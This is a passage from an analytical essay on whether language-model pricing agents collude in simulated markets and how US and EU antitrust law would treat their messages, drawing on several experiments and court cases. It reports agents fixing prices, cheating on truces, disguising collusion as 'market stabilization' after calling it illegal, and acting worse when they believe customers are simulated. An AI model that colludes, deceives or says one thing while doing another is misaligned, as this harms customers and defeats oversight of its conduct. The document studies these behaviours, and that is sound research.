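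The experiment compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each. Both made long-run profit the top priority. The first, the profit prompt, repeated this aim and told the agent not to take actions that would undermine profitability. The second, the undercutting prompt, encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that pricing below the competitor typically leads to more sales. With the undercutting prompt, prices in the last 50 periods averaged 1.69, almost halfway from the competitive price to the price that maximizes joint profit. With the profit prompt, prices were much higher, sometimes above 1.92, and profits came close to the maximum.

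Neither prompt instructs the agents to cooperate with a competitor, and a shop owner could write either one innocently. The difference in prices came from what the wording emphasised, since agents with the profit prompt also knew that undercutting typically sells more. When Fish and colleagues asked new agents whether a price below the competitor's typically sells more, the agents answered yes in 20 out of 20 trials with each prompt.

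In a third version, the agents were told that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. In theory this should make collusion harder, because future losses matter less to the agents, but the average price hardly changed (1.685 compared with 1.689). Prices also stayed above the competitive level when demand varied at random, when one product was better than the other, and when the two agents had different prompts. In the last case, the agent with the undercutting prompt earned more than its rival, so an owner may have a selfish reason to choose the less collusive wording.

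Silent collusion was easier to remove in an auction. Two agents repeatedly bid for an item that was worth the same to both. The winner paid its own bid, so competition should push bids up to the item's full value. Each agent kept on average 11.5 per cent of that value as profit when told in the prompt that lower bids mean lower payments, but 0.6 per cent when told instead that higher bids win more often.

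GPT-4 is an old model, so Fish and colleagues repeated the pricing game in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Over 21 runs with the profit prompt, the average price was 1.79, about 70 per cent of the way from the competitive price to the joint-profit price. The median was 1.72, a little over halfway. Average profit was about 27, well below the near-maximal profits that GPT-4 had earned with the same prompt. The GPT-5.2 agents still priced far above the competitive level without communicating.

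### Why the silent prices stay high

Tacit collusion, in the economist's sense, requires that each agent keep its price high because of how it expects the other to respond. A high price alone does not prove this, since an agent may just be bad at finding its most profitable price.

Fish and colleagues looked for signs of reward and punishment in the price records by estimating how an agent's price depends on its own previous price and its competitor's. With the profit prompt, when a competitor's price was 10 cents lower in one period, the agent's price was about 1 cent lower in the next. About half of any change in the agent's own price then carried over to the following period. Both effects were weaker with the undercutting prompt, which produced lower prices. The pattern resembles rewards and punishments that fade over time.

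The punishments are very mild, however. The replies to a single 10-cent cut total roughly 2 cents, spread over several periods. By the demand formula, an agent that cuts its price from 1.80 to 1.70 for one period gains almost 3 in profit, and replies of that size would offset only about 1 of it. An agent that knew this would keep undercutting. If the threat of retaliation keeps prices up, the agents must be acting as though retaliation would be much harsher than the recorded replies, perhaps because none has yet made a large cut.

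The agents' written plans offer some support for this explanation. Fish and colleagues collected more than 88,000 sentences from these plans and found 239 that mentioned a price war, nearly all about avoiding one. But a model can write one thing and do another, so they devised a test they call implantation. They returned a finished run to an early period, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence such as a warning against drastic price drops, deleted its insights, and had it choose a price again. Everything else about the market was the same, so they could compare the new price with the original one.

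They did this 3,024 times, once for each combination of three sentences about price wars, two agents, 42 runs, and periods 2 to 13. The implanted sentences raised prices by 0.039 on average, about 5 per cent of a monopolist's markup. The effect was almost three times as large for agents with the undercutting prompt as for those with the profit prompt, which suggests that agents with the profit prompt were already inclined to avoid price wars. Under the same procedure, sentences that recommended undercutting lowered prices by 0.038, which suggests that the increase was not caused merely by deleting the insights.

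The written reasoning therefore influences the price, and concern about price wars is one of the things that keep it high. That concern cannot be the whole explanation, because four cents is a small part of the gap between 1.47 and the prices these agents charged. The test also covers only the opening periods, before prices had settled.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that future profits matter. The experiment used the same demand and costs with a smaller, openly available model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and each agent's instructions included a discount factor. Two agents with a discount factor of 0.95 settled at an average price of 1.80. Two with a discount factor of zero, who should care only about the current period, settled at 1.47, exactly the competitive price. A mixed pair settled at 1.62. One would expect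 this pattern if the agents were tacitly colluding, but not if they were merely misjudging the market. It also suggests that the instruction in Fish and colleagues' experiment, which expressed only a vague preference for earlier profit, was too weak to make a difference.

### More sellers, missing data and other algorithms

Keppo and colleagues tested whether silent collusion persists outside a market of two identical agents. They ran each variation ten times and considered prices settled once no two sellers' prices had differed by more than 5 per cent for 100 periods in a row. They stopped a run after 1,000 periods if prices had not settled.

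| Sellers, all patient | Average periods until prices settled | Average price | Competitive price for that number of sellers | Rise above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 195 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% |
| Three | 208 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% |
| Four | 542 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% |
| Five | Did not settle | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% |

The last two columns differ from the published figures because Keppo and colleagues compare every market with the two-seller benchmark of 1.47. On that basis they report increases of 36 per cent for three sellers, 11 for four and 3 for five. But their demand formula gives a lower competitive price for each additional seller. Measured against these lower prices, the increase for five silent agents is larger than 3 per cent. The five-seller price is also the lowest in the market in the final period, so the other four sellers charged at least as much.

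In the corrected figures, collusion is still harder with more agents. Three agents did very well, since 2.00 also maximises joint profit for three sellers. Four agents took more than twice as long as three to settle and ended much further below the best joint price, and five never settled. Keppo and colleagues note that experiments with people in quantity-setting markets also found collusion harder with more sellers.

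Missing data had a large effect too. Keppo and colleagues give a formula for this that is easy to apply to the two sellers at 20. Suppose that a seller's price cut goes undetected unless its rival notices, which happens with probability ρ. If the rival always notices, the high price holds when δ is at least 1/2, as before. In general, it holds when

δ ≥ 1 / (1 + ρ).

If the rival notices only half of the cuts, δ must be at least 0.67, and if it notices one in ten, at least 0.91. If it never notices, no amount of patience is enough. In the experiment, when one of two patient agents could not see its rival's past prices, the average price fell from 1.80 to 1.58, only 7 per cent above the competitive level. The agent without the data held its price near 1.60, and the other learned that it could undercut slightly without provoking a response.

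Prices were also low when a language model competed with a Q-learning program, which learns by trial and error how profitable each price is after each combination of previous prices. Keppo and colleagues first trained pairs of these programs against each other until their preferred prices had stayed the same for 100,000 periods. They then paired a trained program with a language-model agent. Prices never settled within 1,000 periods. The lowest price at the end averaged 1.51 if the program had stopped learning and 1.58 if it was still learning. The language model wrote in its reasoning traces about keeping prices stable to encourage cooperation, but the program's prices kept jumping.

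These results suggest that silent collusion among language models is fragile, but it appeared less fragile in a smaller check with a more capable model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Two patient agents charged an average price of 2.31, and hiding one agent's data on its rival lowered this only to 2.09, still 42 per cent above the competitive price. Hiding such data nearly restored competition with one model but may have far less effect with another.

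The GPT-5-mini results also show why price alone is an unreliable measure of collusion. At 2.31, so many customers buy nothing that each seller earns about 24 per period, barely more than under competition and much less than at 1.92. Customers pay too much at 2.31 whatever the reason, but a price that barely benefits the sellers is weak evidence of skilful coordination. Agents with a discount factor of zero charged 1.05, just above cost, when 1.47 would have been far more profitable. Two patient agents instructed to avoid collusion charged a similar price, about 1.04. In these five-run tests, GPT-5-mini seems to have exaggerated whatever its instructions suggested.

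### Giving the agents a channel

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) reports an early experiment that compares the same market with and without talk. Five language-model sellers and five language-model buyers traded lots of metal for 30 rounds. A lot was worth 80 dollars to each seller and 100 to each buyer, so the competitive price was 90. In every round the sellers named asking prices and the buyers made bids. The highest bids were matched with the lowest asking prices, and each pair traded at the midpoint if the bid was at least the asking price. In ten sessions each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers, and in ten others they could not.

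Sellers with the channel asked for more than 90 on average throughout, and their asking prices grew more alike over time. Without the channel, asking prices were no longer above the competitive level after the first ten rounds. So far this supports the premise that talking matters. The actual trades are less clear:

| | With messages | Without messages |
|---|---|---|
| Average trade price (95% confidence interval) | 90.52 (88.06 to 92.87) | 87.71 (86.18 to 89.69) |
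| Sellers' total profit (95% confidence interval) | 451 (381 to 521) | 613 (385 to 919) |

The intervals overlap in both rows, so the experiment does not establish that messages raised the prices buyers paid. If anything, the sellers who talked did worse. They earned slightly more per lot but sold far fewer lots, because talking helped them agree on asking prices that the buyers would not pay. Human cartels face the same problem, but sellers in the Potsdam experiment did not, because their customers bought automatically at any price up to 10.

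Agrawal and colleagues changed prices more by threatening the sellers than by letting them exchange messages. They added a message to the instructions from a chief executive who threatened to decommission any agent that failed to maintain healthy profit margins. This raised the average trade price from 90.52 to 96.26, with the sellers able to exchange messages in both cases. Total profit did not rise, because the sellers again lost trades by asking too much. Telling the sellers that a regulator was monitoring their messages, and restricting those messages once it detected collusion, lowered the average trade price to 86.24. These measures had no visible effect when combined with the chief executive's threat.

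*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a pricing game with three to eight agents. Each agent bought at the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. Given a private channel, the agents began to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. When the researchers removed all direct channels, the agents used a public board of listings to match one another's prices to the penny.

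Anthropic counts both the price matching and the agreements made in the private channel as collusion, but it gives no price levels, so readers cannot tell how much the private channel raised prices. The matching is also hard to interpret without price levels, because sellers of identical products also match prices when they compete fiercely. The claim of collusion is easier to accept for the private channel, where the agents explicitly agreed on minimum prices, although those minimums may not have been far above cost. Anthropic also does not report how many runs it made, which models it used, or whether groups of eight behaved like groups of three.

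### Whether the laboratory is too simple

One could object that all of these markets are much simpler than real ones. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that theirs leaves out many of the complexities of real markets. Costs never change, no new competitor enters, and in most versions each agent sees every price its rival charged in the last 100 periods. The researchers added random changes in demand, but an agent could still see its rival's price, so it could not mistake weak demand for a secret discount.

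These simplifications make it easier to collude in silence, so pricing agents may not reach 70 per cent of the joint-profit markup in a real market. Consistent with this, Keppo and colleagues found that prices usually fell when they made the agents' situation less uniform. But if sellers have different costs and cannot see each other's discounts, silent coordination should be harder and conversation should help more. A simple market may therefore exaggerate how well agents can collude without a channel and understate how much a channel would add.

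The objection also applies to the human evidence and limits any comparison between people and models. Silent pairs in Potsdam got about half the way to the best joint price, while the DeepSeek agents and GPT-5.2 got about 70 per cent of the way on average. This does not show that the models are better at silent collusion. Undercutting raised a Potsdam seller's profit for a round by 80 per cent, from 50 to 90, while the best undercut in the models' market raises it by only about a fifth. The people also knew that they had ten rounds left to play. With less temptation and more time, they might have done at least as well as the models.

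There is little evidence from real markets so far. Fish and colleagues report that several airlines and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, have adopted generative AI for pricing. Keppo and colleagues consider such deployments too recent to have produced enough public data to be useful. The closest substitute they cite is a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024), which found that algorithmic pricing raised margins only where all the local competitors had adopted it. Those stations used earlier kinds of software, but the finding is some evidence that pricing algorithms can collude without communicating in real markets as well as in the laboratory.

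### What a channel is worth to pricing agents

The clearest benefit of a channel is probably that agents agree on prices sooner. Anthropic's agents had agreed on minimum prices by round 3. The two DeepSeek agents took about 95 periods to find a common price, plus another 100 to confirm that prices were stable. The games and models differ, but the gap is large. How much it matters depends on how often the agents set prices. Agents that reprice every minute would get through 95 periods in about an hour and a half, so a ban on messages would save their customers very little. Agents that set prices once a quarter, like the wood pulp producers, would need almost 24 years.

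It is less certain that a communication channel raises prices in the end. Two patient agents that can see each other's prices get most of the way to the price that maximizes their joint profit without a channel, so adding one may raise prices little. Of these experiments on language models, only the auction reports prices both with and without messages, and the difference of about 3 dollars is within the margin of error.

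Communication probably matters more when there are more sellers. Five silent agents never settled on a price in the experiment by Keppo and colleagues, and five silent sellers in the auction stopped asking for more than the competitive price after ten rounds. Five sellers who could exchange messages kept their asking prices high, and Anthropic's agents agreed on minimum prices in a game with at least three agents. The Supreme Court's premise may therefore be roughly right for markets with five or more pricing agents and wrong for markets with two or three. This pattern is a problem for the law because it underlies Kaplow's paradox of proof.

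It is hardest to judge whether talking makes collusion more stable. The auction sellers' asking prices converged when they could talk. But Anthropic also reports a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if nobody does. The agents in that game could communicate and still all defected at the same time. None of these experiments tests Kandori and Matsushima's idea that communication helps to clear up misunderstandings. A test would need to disturb an established high price and compare agents that can ask about the change with agents that cannot.

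A more informative experiment would put the same model in the same market with and without a private channel, vary the number of sellers from two to eight, and report the prices customers paid relative to the competitive price for each number of sellers. It would also hide some prices, change some costs, and have people play the same game for comparison. It would need several versions of the instructions, because changing a sentence or two in the prompt has so far affected prices at least as much as letting the models talk.

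## When free-text messages between rival agents amount to an agreement

### What the agents write

Many messages that language models have exchanged in simulated markets need little interpretation. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes an auction in which one selling agent wrote to another, "Let's set all asks at 63 next cycle," and added that nobody should undercut.

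Each of these auctions lasted eight rounds and had three buyers and three sellers, all of them language models. The agents were instructed to maximise their cumulative profit. They could send private messages through a channel described as similar to WhatsApp, but the instructions gave no purpose for it and allowed agents to stay silent. The instructions also described the agent as an execution algorithm and left risk checks to another system, which may have encouraged the models to treat legal limits as outside their responsibility.

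Sellers proposed minimum prices, asked one another to confirm them and took turns to win. One seller running on OpenAI's GPT-4o offered to ask 70 while its rival asked 71, and to let the rival win the next round. People have written similar messages. In *Northstar Energy v. Encana*, a 2014 American case that Page mentions, two companies discussed by e-mail how to avoid "bidding each other up" for land leases and how to divide counties between them. The judge allowed the claim to proceed.

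The headline figures from the auctions are less reliable than the messages. A separate model, OpenAI's o3, read the logs and gave each game an "illegality score" out of ten. The share of games that scored seven or more ranged from 19 per cent for one version of xAI's Grok to 75 per cent for another. But o3 counted some conduct that is not a cartel. When the researchers stopped sellers from messaging other sellers, one seller told a buyer to bid 50 against its own ask of 14, so that they would trade at the midpoint of 32. o3 gave this ten out of ten. A buyer and a seller who settle the price of their own trade are bargaining, even if they break the auction's rules. The published messages are also a selection, mostly of proposals, so readers cannot tell from them how often the other sellers accepted.

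Acceptance is easier to see in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the company Andon Labs. Several agents run competing vending machines at one location, and each tries to make the most money and can e-mail the others. According to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which summarises Andon Labs' report, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded all three rivals to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Tangermann reports in *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* that the price of water did rise to $3.

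Later models differed in whether they would start or join a cartel. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five runs with three competitors. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the only one that proposed fixing prices. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never accepted them. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many e-mails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, but that does not explain the whole difference, because a larger share of its e-mails concerned coordination.

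These rates may not carry over to real firms. Fable 5 wrote in its reasoning that the customers were part of a simulation, and a model may behave worse when it assumes nobody can be hurt. But the messages are still realistic enough examples of what agents can write to each other to test the law on.

### One message and five responses

Suppose the two sellers from the earlier example have both been charging 12. Seller A's agent raises its price to 20 and sends seller B's agent a private message saying "let us both hold at 20." Assume for now that each firm is responsible for what its agent writes. The table gives the likely result for five versions of what happens next.

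| What happens | Section 1 of the Sherman Act | Article 101 of the EU Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| B's agent replies "agreed" | Agreement | Agreement |
| B's agent says nothing and moves to 20 | A jury may infer an agreement | Concerted practice, unless B can rebut the presumption |
| B's agent refuses and moves to 20 | No agreement if the refusal is genuine, but A may have broken another law | Probably no concerted practice if the refusal is clear |
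| A's agent sends only its costs and a remark that price wars hurt everyone | No agreement on that evidence alone | Possibly a concerted practice |
| A platform tells both agents to charge 20, and both do | A jury may infer an agreement if each knew that the other had the same message | Concerted practice if B was aware of the message and did not object |

The first row is simple unless an agent breaks the agreement. Reece (2026) quotes an account by the news site TechCrunch of a vending-machine run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. All three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all of its runs,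 compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi.

Cheating does not undo the agreement. American law punishes the exchange of promises, and EU courts reject the defence that a cartel member was only using the cartel to take customers from the others. Sol's case would be different in the United States if it had never meant to keep its word, because a criminal conspiracy there needs at least two parties who really agree. That would not give the other two firms a defence here, because Opus 5 and Kimi K3 had both accepted the same floor. But in a market with only two sellers, the case could depend on what Sol intended when it wrote the proposal.

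### A rival that says nothing and follows

The second row describes Page's tacit agreement, in which one firm communicates a proposal and the other accepts it by conduct. The classic authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). The manager of two Texas cinema chains sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight as addressees. He demanded that they stop later-run cinemas from showing their best films for less than 25 cents or as part of a double bill. The distributors largely complied. There was no direct evidence that they had discussed the demand with each other, but the Court held that they had conspired. It was enough that each knew the plan called for joint action and then took part in it.

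The Court relied on more than the letter. The new terms departed sharply from the distributors' past practice, and a distributor that imposed them alone risked losing business to the others, so each had a reason to comply only if it expected the others to comply too. Both points are weaker against seller B. A is already charging 20 in public by the time B's agent moves, so B can follow without the risk of going first, and could have done so without reading the message. B's decision to match A's price instead of undercutting it is also weak evidence of an agreement, since fear of a price war would explain it too.

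The order of events can make the inference much stronger. Suppose that on Friday, while both sellers were still charging 12, A's agent had written that both should charge 20 from Monday, and both did. On Monday morning B had no public price of 20 to follow. Unless some other event explains why both agents chose that number then, the message is the best explanation. An investigator should therefore establish when each message was sent and when each price changed, to the second if the agents reprice quickly.

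A federal appeals court left this kind of inference to the jury in *Esco Corp. v. United States* (1965), a criminal case about stainless steel pipe. The judges imagined a meeting at which one competitor announces that he will not fix prices with anyone but is going to charge X dollars. Others announce the same price, one says nothing, and all of them then charge X. The court said a jury could find a conspiracy on those facts, though it would not say that a jury had to. "A knowing wink can mean more than words," it observed. Agents can signal agreement in very little text. In the auction experiment by Agrawal and colleagues, the overseer limited sellers to five-character messages when it detected clear collusion, but five characters are still enough to write "20 ok".

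Some American judges would not accept that firms can form an agreement silently, through conduct alone. Page points out that the phrase "preceding agreement" in *Twombly* seems to require that the firms settled something before they acted, whereas firms complete a tacit agreement by acting.

The question is easier to settle under European law. In *Suiker Unie* (1975), a case about sugar producers, the European Court of Justice prohibited any direct or indirect contact whose object or effect is to influence a competitor's conduct or to reveal one's own planned conduct to it. A's message does both, and the firms need not have worked out a plan for the prohibition to apply.

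B still has to take part, but a presumption makes this easier for the authorities to prove. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), representatives of five Dutch mobile operators met once and discussed cutting the commissions they paid to dealers. The court held that one meeting can be enough. A firm that takes part in such an exchange and stays in the market is presumed to use what it learned, unless it proves otherwise. The European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors extend this to a firm that merely receives a competitor's plans by post or e-mail without making clear that it does not want them. B would therefore have to prove that it followed A's public price and not A's message, which a human manager could almost never do.

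### A rival that refuses

If B's agent replies that it will not discuss prices and then moves to 20, the refusal is evidence against an agreement, but it is not conclusive. The first speaker in the *Esco* example also declined to fix prices, just before naming his own. A court would look at what came with the refusal and what followed it. Adding "but we expect to be at 20 shortly" to "We cannot discuss prices" turns a refusal into an acceptance with a disclaimer.

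A genuine refusal protects B under Section 1, and it also protects A, because an agreement needs two parties. One way American enforcers have got around this is to claim attempted monopolisation under Section 2 of the Sherman Act. In 1982 the president of American Airlines telephoned the president of Braniff, a rival at Dallas–Fort Worth airport, and proposed that both raise their fares by 20 per cent. Braniff's president replied that they could not talk about pricing. He also recorded the call, and the government sued. In *United States v. American Airlines* (1984), a federal appeals court accepted that there was no agreement but allowed the Section 2 claim, because the two airlines carried most of the airport's traffic and could have controlled fares there if Braniff had said yes. The same argument would work against seller A, which shares its whole market with B, but not against one seller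 among twenty.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also enforces federal competition law, but under a broader statute. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair methods of competition, and the FTC treats a private invitation to collude as one even if the recipient ignores it. In 2015 it brought such a case against Step N Grip, a company that sold devices to stop rugs from curling. After a round of price cuts, the company had e-mailed its closest competitor to suggest that both sell at $12.95 or $11.95, and the competitor reported the e-mail. Firms in these cases have generally settled, so courts have hardly tested the theory, and the usual penalty is only an order not to do it again. Andon Labs quotes Fable 5 as writing, before it proposed a price-fixing agreement to a rival agent, that "the worst case is he ignores the proposal", but under the FTC's approach even an ignored proposal can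 lead to such an order.

Article 101 has no separate offence of inviting a competitor to collude. If B clearly rejects the message, it has not joined a concerted practice, and A cannot have formed one alone. But B's later conduct also matters. In *Archer Daniels Midland* (2009), the European Court of Justice said that when a firm claims to have distanced itself from a cartel, the test is how the other members understood its conduct. If B refuses on Monday and charges exactly 20 on Tuesday, A may well conclude that B has accepted and refused only to avoid leaving written evidence of an agreement.

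There is some reason to take a refusal to talk seriously. In the Potsdam experiment, people who knew their rival had refused to talk charged low prices even when they then discussed prices anyway. Nobody seems to have run the same test on language models.

### Costs and a complaint about price wars

In the fourth version, A's agent makes no proposal but writes that its unit cost is 10 and that price wars hurt everyone. B, whose cost is also 10, can then work out that both sellers do best at 20. If A's cost had been 15, A might have preferred a different price from B and would have been less able to survive a price war.

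In the United States, the message would probably not prove an agreement by itself. *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978) held that competitors who exchange price data do not automatically break the law, and that the effect on competition depends mainly on the structure of the market and the kind of information. Information about costs is less like a promise than information about prices. Page's definition of a tacit agreement requires rivals to communicate their competitive intentions. A fact about costs is not an intention, although the remark about price wars comes close. If the two agents then moved to 20 together, a plaintiff would use the message as evidence of an agreement that does not appear in the record.

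EU law is stricter. In *Dole v Commission* (2015), banana importers had phoned each other before setting their weekly prices to discuss market conditions and likely price trends. The European Court of Justice upheld the finding that these conversations had the object of restricting competition, because they reduced each importer's uncertainty about what the others would do. In a market with two sellers, a private message about costs and price wars could easily have the same object.

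Vague language of this kind had little effect on people in Potsdam, but it may affect a language model more. The remark that price wars hurt everyone closely resembles sentences that raised prices slightly when Fish and colleagues inserted them into their agents' plans. But those agents read the sentences in their own notes, and an agent might give less weight to the same words from a competitor.

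Agents can also choose vague wording to disguise collusion. Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". An agent's private reasoning can thus show why it sent an innocuous-sounding message. Investigators seldom have such evidence about a human manager.

### A message through a platform

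Sellers on an online marketplace may all receive the same message from the operator without writing to each other. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the platform as the hub and the sellers as spokes. The European Court of Justice considered an example in *Eturas* (2016). Lithuanian travel agencies sold trips through a shared booking system. In 2009 its administrator sent them a message through the system saying that online discounts would be capped at 3 per cent, then changed the software to apply the cap. An agency could still give a larger discount, but only by taking extra technical steps. The national competition authority fined thirty agencies, some of which said they had never read the message.

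The court held that an authority cannot infer that an agency knew of the message merely because the administrator sent it, since that would conflict with the presumption of innocence. The authority can infer knowledge if other evidence also supports that conclusion, and the agency may then try to show that it did not receive the message or had not looked at it. An agency that did know can be presumed to have taken part unless it publicly distanced itself, reported the matter to the authorities or produced other evidence to the contrary, such as proof that it had regularly given discounts above the cap. The agencies did not know exactly who else had received the message, so the court accepted that a clear objection to the administrator could be enough.

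On the same facts, an American plaintiff relying on *Interstate Circuit* would have to show that each seller knew its rivals had received the same request, and that it complied because it expected them to comply too. If the platform writes separately to each agent and none can tell that the others have heard from it, the sellers may each have an arrangement with the platform but none with one another. They lose that defence if the message is addressed to "all sellers in this category".

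### When reading the message is enough to change the price

All of these rules assume that a person receives a message, becomes aware of what it says, and then decides whether to act on it. For a pricing agent, receiving and understanding a message can be hard to separate from deciding whether to act on it. Any new message becomes part of the input from which the model computes a price, so a rival's message can change that price even if the agent never replies and the message never appears in its reasoning trace.

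The effect can also outlast the message. In the experiment by Agrawal and colleagues, sellers could save one new memory each round and saw all their earlier memories in every later round. If a seller read a proposal in round 1 and noted that prices should stay near 95, it would still have seen that note in round 30, perhaps with no record of where the idea came from. Agrawal and colleagues also had another model score the sellers' reasoning, excluding the messages, for signs of coordination. The scores were higher when sellers could message each other, so messaging evidently affected the reasoning behind their prices. But those sellers both sent and received messages, so the scores cannot isolate the effect of reading them.

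The *Eturas* question of whether a recipient was aware of a message is in one respect easier to answer for AI agents. A travel agent can plausibly claim not to have opened a message, but a log can show whether the text was in the model's input when it chose the price. If a filter had already removed the message, the AI agent was not aware of it in any relevant sense.

The presumption in *T-Mobile* could also become testable. Investigators could rerun B's agent from the moment before it moved to 20, a hundred times with A's message in the input and a hundred times without it, keeping A's public price the same. If the agent chose 20 in 90 of the runs with the message and in 40 of those without it, the message made a large difference. If the figures were 90 and 88, B would almost certainly have followed A's public price anyway, and its owner would have the proof to the contrary that a human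 manager lacks. The test needs the same version of the model and a complete copy of its input, which a firm might not keep unless a regulator required it.

Showing that a message changed the price does not show that anyone accepted it. Suppose A disguised its message as an instruction from B's head office to charge 20, and B's agent obeyed. The message caused the price, but A deceived B, and it would be odd to call B a party to an agreement with A. Conversely, B's agent might reply "agreed" when it would have charged 20 anyway. The message then had no effect on the price, but the exchange of promises is still unlawful.

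Acceptance therefore has to mean something between influence and a formal reply. One workable test is whether the agent's software identified the message as a competitor's proposal about prices and the agent then priced in line with it, when it probably would not have done so otherwise. This test covers an agent that follows the proposal without replying, but excludes one that was deceived and one that would have changed its price anyway. It also excludes an agent that was influenced by a hint about price wars but did not represent the hint as a proposal. The EU rule works better for that case because it can prohibit A's disclosure and B's failure to object without proof of how B's agent interpreted the disclosure.

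### How an agent could distance itself

A manager who hears competitors discussing prices can object, leave the room and call a lawyer. An agent can easily object too, but it is less clear how much its objection should count, because an agent's statements about its own future conduct are a poor guide to that conduct. Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing and later pursued it. According to TechRepublic, Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, then moved towards similar coordination anyway, including by proposing price floors or a split of products between the sellers.

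A firm can make its agent forget a competitor's proposal, whereas a person who leaves the room still remembers it. B's firm could delete A's message from the agent's input and notes, then have a fresh copy of the agent set the next price. If A also received a refusal, this would show both that B had rejected the proposal and that the proposal was not influencing B's price. If the fresh copy still chose 20 because A was charging 20, B would be adapting to a public price, which both legal systems allow.

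An agent can report the message only if a person or an authority receives the report. In the vending-machine runs with Opus 5, the agents could e-mail management, but every e-mail got the same automated reply, saying the report might or might not be acted upon. A firm with that arrangement could not credibly claim that its agent had reported a competitor's approach. Its claim would be stronger if messages about prices went straight to its lawyers and the agent could not answer them.

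Under *Eturas*, a firm can also defend itself by showing that it consistently ignored the plan. This defense suits agents well, because their prices are recorded. If the platform had told everyone to charge 20 and B's agent kept charging 12, the agent's price history would be better evidence against the accusation than any refusal.

### Messages that rivals have good reason to send

A firm could avoid these problems by forbidding its agent to communicate with competitors, but this would also keep the agent from arranging the deals competitors often make with one another. A vending-machine operator that runs out of water may buy some from the operator next to it, and a builder may subcontract to a firm that bid against it. Such deals require the two firms to discuss prices.

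It helps to distinguish the price at which rivals trade with each other from the price each charges its own customers. "I can sell you fifty bottles at 1.80" is an offer, but adding "if you charge at least 3" fixes a competitor's retail price, and the sale makes that price easier to enforce. Software could screen for such conditions, but imperfectly, because a supply contract can affect retail prices without mentioning them.

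Suppose one of the two sellers, B, has run out of stock and the other, A, whose cost is 10, supplies it at 18. B now loses money on any sale below 18. A has no reason to go below 18 either, because it earns 8 on every unit B sells and would earn only 7 by winning the customer itself at 17. Competition therefore won't push the retail price below 18, even though neither agent has said anything about retail prices.

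Whether customers lose depends on what would have happened without the deal. With B out of stock, A could have charged them 20, so the deal saves them 2. But if B could have bought the same goods elsewhere at 10 and signed with A for some other reason, customers pay 8 more than they would have under competition. The messages might be identical in both cases, so a court would have to examine B's other sources of supply.

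Claude World reports that when an agent running on GPT-5.2 ran short of stock in the vending-machine simulation, Opus 4.6 sold it goods at markups of 22 to 75 per cent. That looks like hard bargaining with a competitor in trouble, which competition law generally permits. Fable 5 went further and planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. If the competitor had signed a contract on those terms, there would have been a written agreement, but a search of the messages for a price-fixing proposal might have found only an offer to supply drinks.

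## Prices, listings and public statements as signals

A firm that forbids its agent to message competitors must still let it post prices and describe what it sells. Competitors' agents will read both, because they need to know rival prices to set their own. Carlton, Gertner and Rosenfield (1997) observed in *Communication Among Competitors* that a business that informs its customers and investors cheaply often informs its competitors too, whether or not it means to. A public statement can be both an ordinary notice to customers and a message to a rival.

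### What a signal costs

A signal is an action, such as a price change, that a seller takes partly to tell a rival something. Economists distinguish costly signals from cheap talk. A message saying that a seller would like a price of 20 is cheap talk, because a seller that plans to undercut its rival can send it too. If seller A raises its price from 12 to 20 alone and gives up a period's profit of 100, that is a costly signal, and seller B has more reason to believe that A wants a higher price.

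Even a costly signal can be a bargain. Suppose A tries a price of 20 for one period and returns to 12 if B does not follow. If B does follow, A earns 400 more in every later period. Writing π for the chance that B follows, the attempt is worthwhile when

π · 400δ / (1 − δ) > 100.

At δ = 0.9, a chance of about 3 per cent is enough.

Software can make the attempt even cheaper. If a period is a day and customers arrive evenly, posting a price of 20 for one minute costs A about 7 cents in lost profit. Posting it at four in the morning, when nobody is shopping, is free, as is announcing a price for next month and withdrawing it next week. But some statements can be expensive. A shop that promises to match any lower price has to give a discount when a customer brings in a competitor's advertisement. The cost of a signal therefore helps a rival decide whether to believe it, but it does not distinguish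 ordinary pricing from an exchange of messages.

### Where a signal gets its meaning

Page's *Signaling and Agreement in Antitrust Law* sorts signals by how they get their meaning. A conventional signal is an action to which a culture has given a specific meaning, such as a nod. A prearranged signal looks innocent to outsiders, but the parties have agreed to treat it as significant. For example, two managers might agree that a full-page advertisement on Sunday means a price rise on Monday. An implicit signal has an ordinary meaning for a wider audience and a special one for rivals.

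Conventional and prearranged signals can form or carry out an express agreement just as words can. If one seller asks "shall we both charge 20?" and the other nods, they have agreed. Implicit signals are harder to classify, and they matter most in practice. Page reports that courts do not treat a bare public announcement of present or even future prices as creating an agreement, even if it helps rivals keep prices high, because people other than rivals use the information. But he thinks a formally public announcement can bring about an agreement if its implicit meaning is aimed at rivals and nobody else learns anything useful from it.

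### Fares that nobody could buy yet

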